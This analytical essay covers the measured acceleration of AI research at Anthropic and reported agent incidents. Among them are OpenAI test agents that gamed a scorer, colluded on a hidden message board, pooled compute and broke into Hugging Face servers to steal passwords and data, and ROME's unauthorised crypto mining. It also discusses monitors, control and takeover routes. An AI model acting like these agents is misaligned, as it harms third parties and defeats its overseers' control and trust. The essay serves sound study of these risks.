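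METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the scores give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggested that the index may have understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

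It is harder to establish how much of this is due to AI. METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) was not the cause. It thought other factors probably contributed in late 2025. It also reported that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help.

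Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR also admitted that criticising such redactions could affect its future access to companies.

Anthropic's public statements have been less informative than its private ones. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared two versions of the company's August risk report. The public version said that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models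 posed little catastrophic risk, but said they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The speed-up may have a cause other than AI research assistants. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a collection of comments begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models also began improving about twice as fast that year, when the company introduced reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Nobody credited AI coding agents for that, because they weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's trend shows no such break in 2024 but a similar one in late 2025, so Anthropic may have made the same one-off jump later.

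METR says that AI now sustains the faster pace, whatever started it, but its reasons are redacted. A single doubling is consistent with both a one-off jump and a self-reinforcing process. More data would help to distinguish them, because progress should stay fast but steady after a one-off jump, and should keep getting faster if the process is self-reinforcing.

### What "leading" research means

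In its September 2026 post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic estimated that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology site, describes the method. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July, and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 narrow categories at its lowest level. Claude then studied how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model rated each kind on a scale devised by Epoch AI, from AL0 for no AI involvement to AL5 for work that AI does alone.

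An AI "leads" at AL4, where it does most of the task from high-level instructions and people only supervise. Claude didn't reach AL5 in any of the work measured, but it was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of it.

An obvious weakness of these figures is that they come from a company's model rating the same company's model. Anthropic plans to embed outside evaluators who would monitor such figures. The rise from under 1% to 26% may also exaggerate how much changed in six months, because the percentages count tasks that passed a threshold. If many tasks were just below AL4 in February, a modest improvement could have moved them over it.

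The share of the work that AI leads also doesn't measure how much AI speeds up the whole. If the 26% that Claude led had taken no time and everything else had taken as long as before, the whole would have gone only about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). So if AI did double the pace of progress, much of the gain must have come from work that people still led.

### The part that stays slow

The same arithmetic, known in computing as Amdahl's law, limits what a partial helper can achieve. If AI makes a fraction *p* of the work *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole goes

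1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times as fast. Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, and AI makes 80% of it ten times faster. Those 80 hours shrink to 8, the other 20 stay as they were, and the project takes 28 hours. It is about 3.6 times as fast, and the slow part now takes up 71% of the time.

| Share of the work AI speeds up | How much faster AI does it | Speed-up of the whole |
|---|---|---|
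| 80% | 10 times | 3.6 times |
| 80% | 20 times | 4.2 times |
| 80% | Instantly | 5 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 5.3 times |

Extending AI's help from 80% to 90% of the work is therefore worth more than making it infinitely fast at the 80%. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds a growth model on this distinction. In the model, better technology lets AI do more research with the same amount of computing and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. Research needs all the tasks, so a shortage in one kind holds back the others.

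Some evidence suggests that the human share of AI development is shrinking. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which a model tries to reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had almost saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. Choosing what to try next is probably harder to automate. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment on difficult decisions from real research sessions, in which Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026.

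If AI really has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the reasons. (She is at METR, but had no part in the assessment and didn't see the unredacted version.)

1. An AI's capability depends on the quality of its algorithms and on training compute. If only the algorithms are improving faster, they must improve two to three times as fast for capability to advance twice as fast.
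2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, labour must rise by the square of the desired speed-up, or four to nine times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, which raises the requirement to perhaps ten times.

Cotra noted that Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. The match is striking, but staff surveys are poor evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, its question framing, and the general difficulty of getting accurate answers to such surveys. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* made the more basic complaint that Anthropic hadn't said what the question was or how long people spent answering it.

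The tenfold figure is also hard to reconcile with Amdahl's law. If a tenth of researchers' work still went at the old speed, the whole could go at most ten times as fast, and only if AI did the rest instantly. One possible explanation is that researchers change their mix of work. When AI makes coding faster, they can run more experiments and spend less time deciding which ones are worth running. Thomas Kwa of METR analysed Anthropic's report that its staff were producing eight times as much code. If coding had filled half of each researcher's time and the other half had been a strict bottleneck, output could at most have doubled. Researchers must therefore have changed their mix of work to some extent, unless much of the extra code was wasted. The other possible explanation is that AI caused less of the acceleration than METR thinks.

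### Whether computing power holds the process back

Even researchers who worked instantly would have to wait for their experiments to run. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how well one input can replace another. When *σ* is near zero, more labour is useless without more computing, and vice versa, but when *σ* is above 1, plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. The table below assumes that the two start out equally important and that the computing available for experiments stays fixed.

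| *σ* | Research output with ten times the labour | Research output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | No change | No change |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | No ceiling |
| 2 | 4.3 times | No ceiling |

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tried to estimate *σ* from data on AI companies, and its two models gave opposite results. In the baseline model, computing and labour were strong substitutes, so scarce computing need not stop a self-accelerating process. The alternative model, which allowed for frontier experiments needing more and more computing, put *σ* at about zero. The data on research computing and wages were limited, but the results suggest that the effect of fixed computing depends on how researchers can test ideas. It would be a small obstacle if tests on small models are enough, and a serious one if ideas must be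 tested at full size.

Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argued that METR's result counts against the most pessimistic view. Progress had doubled when labour grew much faster, even though the growth of computing had not sped up, and he argued that a *σ* near zero would have prevented this. He thought computing could still become a bottleneck later, which he had always found the most plausible version of the worry. Some algorithms may also work only in very large models, in which case researchers couldn't discover them without more training compute.

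Davidson's inference depends on experiments not having received extra computing, and Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, questioned exactly that. A company whose researchers suddenly get more done has a strong incentive to buy them more computing for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is a different thing. Tadepalli used a model in which

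software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45.

If research computing stays fixed, labour must rise about 3.5-fold to double progress. If both rise together, doubling each is enough. Tadepalli concluded that AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50%. A rough calculation gives 44%, which is METR's 80% multiplied by the 55% of the combined effect that labour accounts for when both rise.

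This seems a strong objection to the 80% figure, though it rests on what Anthropic had reason to do, not on published data about what it did. The acceleration would still be real, but it would depend more on resources, because the extra progress would have required extra chips as well as better models. Tadepalli concluded that his account favours regulations that restrict computing for research.

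### Thorstad's doubts about an intelligence explosion

An intelligence explosion would require AI to keep accelerating its own development until it produced superintelligence. Thorstad has argued that nobody has given good enough reasons to expect this. Good ideas get harder to find as a field matures, so researchers have to work harder to maintain the same rate of progress. One slow component can hold up a whole process. Growth also runs into limits on energy and materials, and very large increases in computing power have often brought much smaller gains in what computers can do.

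These points become easier to compare with the help of a simple equation. Let *A* be the quality of AI's algorithms, and suppose that it improves at the rate

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*ε*,

where *k* is a constant. Each time *A* doubles, its percentage growth rate is multiplied by 2^(*ε* − 1). With *ε* = 1.2, growth gets about 15% faster with every doubling, and the process explodes. With *ε* = 0.8, it gets about 13% slower each time. AI is helping to improve AI in both cases, so feedback alone doesn't produce an explosion.

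*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) separates two feedback loops that determine this total. In the first, better algorithms affect how easy the next ones are to find. In the second, better algorithms produce more capable AIs, which do more of the research. The first loop weakens as ideas get harder to find, which is Thorstad's point. Shortages of human labour, data, or computing for experiments and training weaken the second.

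Supporters of faster timelines can reply that the recent figures already include these slowdowns. Cotra allowed for ideas becoming harder to find and still thought that a naive extrapolation implied superintelligence within a year, if the acceleration compounds. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) took this as a sign that the situation is grim, but regretted that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

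The replies make an early stall look less likely. But a year without a visible bottleneck is weak evidence about *ε*, which depends on whether each improvement makes the next one come sooner. Davidson revised his view only moderately and thought that an explosion "could go either way", which seems about right. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology had reached a similar position in *When AI Builds AI*, which warns that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance. Thorstad's case therefore still counts against confident forecasts of an explosion, but much less against the expectation of very capable AI. Davidson estimates that automating AI research would make progress two to three times as fast even if it never accelerated after that.

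### Progress without a leap

On capability, the measurements at Anthropic largely remove the need to assume the sudden leap that Davis objected to. Customers and investors pay for each generation of models, and each generation needs only to be useful enough to justify building the next. A slow process could take longer than an intelligence explosion and still reach the same level.

Gradual progress, however, makes another part of the takeover argument harder to defend, because rivals and defenders will tend to have models nearly as good as the leader's. The pace still matters, because a six-month lead at double speed equals a year of progress at the old rate. Whether that lead would be a decisive strategic advantage depends on what the leader could do with it in the physical world, which faster research alone doesn't determine.

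Speeding up its own development doesn't give an AI the physical resources it needs, either. The Decoder reports that computing power would still limit the pace in the most extreme scenario Anthropic describes, in which AI improves itself without people. The supply of chips and electricity limits every developer, even though the world's computing capacity is growing fast. A company can raise its share by spending more, but the AI can't unless somebody lets it control the budget, and it would lose the data centres if it left the company.

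A developer can therefore cut off a model's resources at any stage if someone notices a reason to. People do little of this monitoring themselves. According to IT之家, Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August, and an automated monitor blocked about one in every 47,000. A second system flags around 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and about 50 of those reach a human reviewer.

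## Incidents and the resources people already give AI agents

A developer can switch off a misbehaving model only after noticing the misbehavior. In July 2026, OpenAI took eleven days to notice that agents it was testing had found ways to communicate with one another and reach the internet. By the time a security alert exposed them, the agents had broken into another company's servers and one of OpenAI's own research systems. Because nobody had set this up to study resource-seeking, the prompts contained no hints of it. But the conditions were also uncontrolled, so the causes are harder to separate than in a planned test.

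### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's fullest account of the incident is *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into practice software and retrieve a hidden answer. It ran the models with fewer safeguards than its public products have, to find out what they could do. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of its models. The agents rarely gave up, and those that were stuck began looking for the answers elsewhere.

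AI agents used a shared system on OpenAI's network as a message board, and about 1,200 of them joined, according to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*. Within four hours, they had a cheat that would have worked on every task. 80,000 Hours gives career advice and regards losing control of AI as the world's most pressing problem.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what researchers from METR and Redwood Research found in about 1,300 transcripts. The agents carried on because they had read a paper about the test and mistakenly feared that the automatic scorer would fail them if it saw that they had cheated. They spent the next several days trying to make the cheating look legitimate. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, most often to learn how the scorer worked.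 OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check for cheating in this way, so the effort added nothing to their scores.

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained passwords and some private data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that the agents tampered with the company's public models and datasets. Most of the agents, including those coordinating the work, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and nobody knows why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

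Agents in a separate test run later found keys that the first group had left behind, and gained administrator access to a research cluster at OpenAI. This set off the alert on 19 July, and OpenAI then began shutting down the runs.

According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, so the only account of the later break-in at OpenAI comes from the company itself. The investigators also had help from GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved. They noticed no lies in its analysis, but Platformer, a technology newsletter, quotes them admitting that they might have missed some.

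### Servers and passwords for the sake of a test score

The agents had no use for Hugging Face's servers except as a means to something else, as instrumental convergence predicts. The case also resembles Bostrom's agent with 32 paperclips. Most of these agents already had the right answer but kept going for days because they weren't certain it would count.

Some agents lost sight of their own tasks and, according to OpenAI, pursued access, information and passwords that might be useful to the group. Greenblatt also lists shared infrastructure and passwords among the reasons agents gave for joining the attack, though they cited these less often than fooling the scorer.

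A simpler explanation, habit learned in training, accounts for some of this. During a training run that contributed to the main model, OpenAI found that complex cheating, such as searching for hidden files and probing the limits of the tools, was becoming more common, and the training then reinforced it. An agent rewarded for probing its surroundings may keep doing so out of something like habit, without working out that passwords are useful for almost any goal. The transcripts contain plenty of explicit reasoning about usefulness, so habit is probably not the whole explanation. Still, the habit explanation predicts that a model trained differently would behave differently, whereas the strong form of instrumental convergence predicts much the same behaviour from nearly all capable agents.

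The agents did bootstrap during the incident. One agent with a small budget passed its work to another that had the same task and a larger budget. Agents used the message board to pool computing power that OpenAI had assigned to separate runs. One group also left behind keys that gave the next group a better start.

However, every step ran on OpenAI's chips and electricity, which the agents got for free because the company wanted to see what they could do. At the price estimated earlier for a rack of new chips, running 1,200 agents would cost about $72,000 a month, and probably much more for a model that reasoned at such length. An escaped group would have had to find that money before it sent its first message.

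### What limited the damage

The agents were far from omnipotent. Besides misunderstanding the scorer, they got in one another's way, and one group complained on the message board that another had ignored its requests to pause. They were also gullible. One agent had doubts about running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but dropped those doubts when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

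Some agents refused to take part, and a few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. This weakens Bostrom's suggestion that an AI might not have the divided interests of human organisations. Nearly all of these agents were copies of one model, yet they argued, duplicated work and disobeyed. Running many copies of one model evidently doesn't make them act as one agent, though later models may coordinate better.

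The defenders were competent and had similar tools. Hugging Face detected and analysed the intrusion largely with AI. OpenAI did worse. One of its teams had seen an agent using a message board in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how much this mattered. They rebuilt the affected system, which wiped the board, but the agents had a new board running by 8 July.

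OpenAI had software that checks models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but had not applied it to these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. This estimate is probably optimistic, since OpenAI made it after learning what to look for, but it suggests that easy precautions were missing.

The outcome was partly due to luck in which target the agents chose. They were looking for test answers, so a company that hosts datasets was a sensible choice. 80,000 Hours asks what a similar group would have done to a bank or a hospital with weaker security. The harm would then depend much less on the agents' power than on what happened to be in their way.

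### The report that ROME mined cryptocurrency

A few months earlier, a stranger story had circulated about ROME, an AI agent built by a team backed by the Chinese company Alibaba. In the story, ROME took computers and used them to make money, which looked like a textbook case of resource-seeking. The story comes from about a page of a long technical paper, *Let It Flow* (2025).

The team learned of the problem when Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the team's training servers, including some that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected an outside attacker or a faulty setting. When the alerts continued, it compared their times with its own records and found that they coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. In the most striking case, the agent had opened a connection to an outside computer that could have let someone bypass the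 firewall. It had also diverted graphics processors from training to mining. The team wrote that the agent had not been prompted to do these things and that its tasks did not require them.

*Let It Flow* calls the behaviour an "instrumental side effect" of using tools during training, which could mean a deliberate means to an end or just a by-product. It gives no amounts mined, no duration and no quotation of the model's reasoning. A LessWrong post, *The first confirmed instance of an LLM going rogue for instrumental reasons*, went further and claimed the model had concluded that money would help it finish its task, which the paper does not report. Commenters under the post pointed out most of this. One also noticed that the passage appears in the part of the paper about collecting training data, so the model responsible may have been one of those that generated examples for ROME.

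Another commenter quoted a follow-up attributed to the team. According to this follow-up, the model had been given a security audit in which it had to find out why a server's processor was unusually busy. It went off course and simulated a cryptocurrency miner to create a suspicious process to investigate. If that is right, the mining was closer to a mishandled test than to theft, and the money was irrelevant. However, this account fits poorly with the paper's statement that the behaviour had nothing to do with the task.

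So ROME is good evidence that an agent in training can misuse the computers it runs on, but not that it wanted resources. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) reports that the alarms led to ROME being stopped and links the case to the theory of convergent instrumental goals. The alarms deserve more attention here than the theory, because they came from an ordinary commercial firewall that detected the agent's activity without being designed for rogue AI.

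A case from October 2026 more closely resembles the paperclip example. Amir (2026), in *Some agents exhibited unintended web-browsing behavior*, reports that agents that the Chinese company Tencent was testing made more than 2,600 attempts in 11 days to get past the defences of Alibaba's map service. They were trying to find out which gate people use at a zoo, a fact of almost no value. This supports Bostrom's point that a system can pursue a silly goal with great persistence. But the agents were after information, and this kind of persistence is still a long way from building up resources.

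### Cyber harm or half a takeover

Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, gives the best-known sceptical reading of the Hugging Face attack in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*. He thinks the attack represents the harm people should expect if the laboratories carry on as they are, "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk". In his view, OpenAI took a common technology that millions of programmers use with few problems, added dangerous features, removed restrictions and let it loose. He compares this to putting a fleet of experimental self-driving cars on the motorway in the hope that one avoids crashing long enough to win a contest.

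Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, reached almost the opposite conclusion. Platformer quotes her as writing that the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", by a route that begins with taking over the AI company. She thought another equally large jump in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could lead agents to try very hard to keep a hidden operation running inside the company.

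Newport seems right that the damage was limited and that negligence played a part. Nobody died, no essential service failed, and the missing safeguards were available. But negligence doesn't weaken the takeover argument, because its proponents have always assumed that somebody will make mistakes. Newport's broader confidence depends on his claim that language models are many innovations away from superintelligence, and the pace of progress measured at Anthropic makes that forecast hard to rely on.

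Cotra's fraction is hard to assess because nobody knows how long the whole route is. Most of the qualities she lists concern what agents are inclined to do. The agents would also need to stay hidden for months, obtain computers that nobody could switch off, and eventually hold their own against states. The July agents had hardly begun to do any of this, but they were useful evidence about the first part of the route. Agents inside an AI company don't need their own money or chip factory while the company keeps paying, so until someone finds out what they are doing, they avoid the shortages that would cripple an escaped AI.

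Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* cites the policy analyst Samuel Hammond's distinction between an AI that misbehaves, as these agents did, and one that goes fully rogue, meaning that it has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control. The July events don't show whether the agents would have resisted being switched off if that had threatened their score, a question the essay also raises. The agents tampered with records, but Greenblatt writes that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, as opposed to the scorer.

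### Mueller on production systems

Mueller's wider objection is that skill at calculation doesn't confer control of the physical world. He also wrote in 2025 that this sort of behaviour had not appeared in production systems, meaning those that customers use. The best-documented cases since then don't contradict his literal claim, because OpenAI and Tencent were testing their agents and the ROME team was generating training data.

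The same holds for two disclosures that followed the Hugging Face attack, both listed by 80,000 Hours. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three in which its models had left the test and intruded on real companies. It blamed an outside evaluator's faulty set-up. AISI found unsanctioned actions against real targets in 10 of 122 runs of one cyber test. The second rate is nearly 4,000 times the first, so the rates depend far more on the test than on the nature of AI.

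A result from OpenAI supports Mueller more directly. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks the infrastructure around it during ExploitGym. Running the model with ChatGPT's instructions and software could lower that rate more than a hundredfold.

A hundredfold reduction in the rate of attacks may not reduce their number, because customers use agents far more than testers do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent attacks its surroundings in 1% of very hard tasks when tested without the production software, and in 0.01% with it. Ten thousand test runs would then produce 100 attacks, and so would a million hard tasks set by customers. Few customers set an agent impossible hacking problems, so the real rate is surely lower. But a rate too low to notice in one company's tests could still cause regular incidents among the public.

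Mueller's statement also relies on a sharper distinction between testing and production than exists. Greenblatt estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol, which has a public version, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity in the Hugging Face case. The servers it helped attack were another company's production systems. An agent that steals data during a test still harms the people whose data it takes.

### Accounts that people hand over

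Unlike the July agents, which had to steal passwords, personal agents get them from their users. To book a trip or pay a bill, an agent needs to be able to log in to websites and spend money, and often to read its owner's email, so anyone who wants help with such errands has a reason to give it that access.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 million people each let an agent spend $100 a month. Together, the agents would direct $1 billion a month. In their first month, they would direct as much money as the AI in the earlier calculation accumulated after about 17 months of doubling its money.

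The comparison is unfair in an important way, because the billion would belong to 10 million people with different wishes. An agent that buys its owner's groceries has no more power than a person shopping from a list. The money would become a single pool only if the agents acted alike against their owners' wishes. If they shared a developer and a model, a flaw in one would probably be a flaw in all, and the July agents showed that copies can find one another and cooperate without anyone arranging it. Still, banks can freeze accounts, users can disconnect their agents, and a sudden change in the spending of millions of people would be very hard to hide.

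Ordinary fraud looks like the more immediate danger. OpenAI admitted that its agents are "not thoroughly discerning about whom they collaborate with". An agent that follows an order because a stranger typed "GO" is risky to trust with a bank account, especially if it also reads its owner's email, because strangers can write to it there.

A personal agent starts with its owner's accounts, contacts and permission to act, because it wouldn't be much use without them. This undermines the picture, as in Gans's model, of an AI that starts with nothing and has to struggle to get its first dollar.

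### Losing influence by delegation

Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their influence over the future through a long series of decisions to let AI do things, even if no AI attacks or escapes.

They argue that large institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because the institutions need them. A company needs workers and customers, a government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and a culture needs people to create its ideas and pass them on. A ruler who starves the population loses the army and the tax revenue. If AI can do most of this work better and more cheaply, institutions depend less on people, and the formal rights that rest on that dependence may weaken too.

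A hypothetical shipping firm shows how this could happen on a small scale. It employs 50 people to negotiate contracts and gives them agents that draft the terms. The agents do well, so the staff start checking only one contract in ten. A competitor stops checking altogether and undercuts the firm's prices, so the firm stops checking too. Five years later, nobody at the firm knows how to negotiate a contract, and most of its suppliers also use agents. The owners could in theory still stop using the agents, but the firm would be bankrupt within a month.

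No agent in this story sought power, and each did what its employer asked. Across an economy, the process could reinforce itself. Companies that profit from AI would lobby for rules that suit them, governments would come to depend on taxing those profits, and voters would form their opinions with the help of AI. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of human influence could become permanent, because people would no longer have the means to reverse it.

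This argument doesn't depend on omnipotence, because no AI has to win a contest against humanity. Delegation weakens humanity and so lowers *D*, the power needed to defeat it. Delegation could even make *D* irrelevant, since the institutions that end up ignoring people might consist of thousands of unrelated systems, none of which could defeat anyone alone.

The response to the Hugging Face attack is a small example. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause a run after the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. It eventually wants a monitoring system that can shut runs down by itself. Automatic shutdown is a sensible precaution against agents that work faster than people can read, but it would also let software decide when to use the off switch, which critics of takeover stories usually count among humanity's main advantages.

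A good objection to all this is that losing a job isn't the same as losing influence. Pensioners and shareholders don't work for the institutions that support them, and they seem to do all right. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners are a minority in a society that still runs on other people's labour, and that nobody has seen what happens to property and voting rights when almost everyone is economically unnecessary. That is a reason for concern, but they would also be admitting that there is no precedent to learn from.

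People have also delegated a great deal to markets, civil servants and machines, and on the whole gained more control over their lives. But those arrangements always needed people to run them. AI might remove that need, as it does in Mohseni's bargaining model.

The most serious objection seems to be that if the agents really served their users, they would presumably warn them about the long-term danger and help organise a response. Millions of competent advisers should make people better at defending their interests. The argument therefore succeeds only if the agents are subtly unfaithful or people fail to act together despite excellent advice. The second is entirely possible. The shipping firm's owners could fully understand their situation and still be unable to stop, because being the only firm to stop would ruin them. But in that case gradual disempowerment is a coordination problem.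 Laws and agreements have sometimes solved such problems, and a slow process at least leaves time to try.

It is also hard to say what would count as evidence. Whether people can take a task back, and how difficult that would be, would be a better measure than the number of people who use agents, since someone whose agent books flights has lost no meaningful influence. The shipping firm lost that ability some time between the first draft contract and the fifth year, probably without anyone recording the date.
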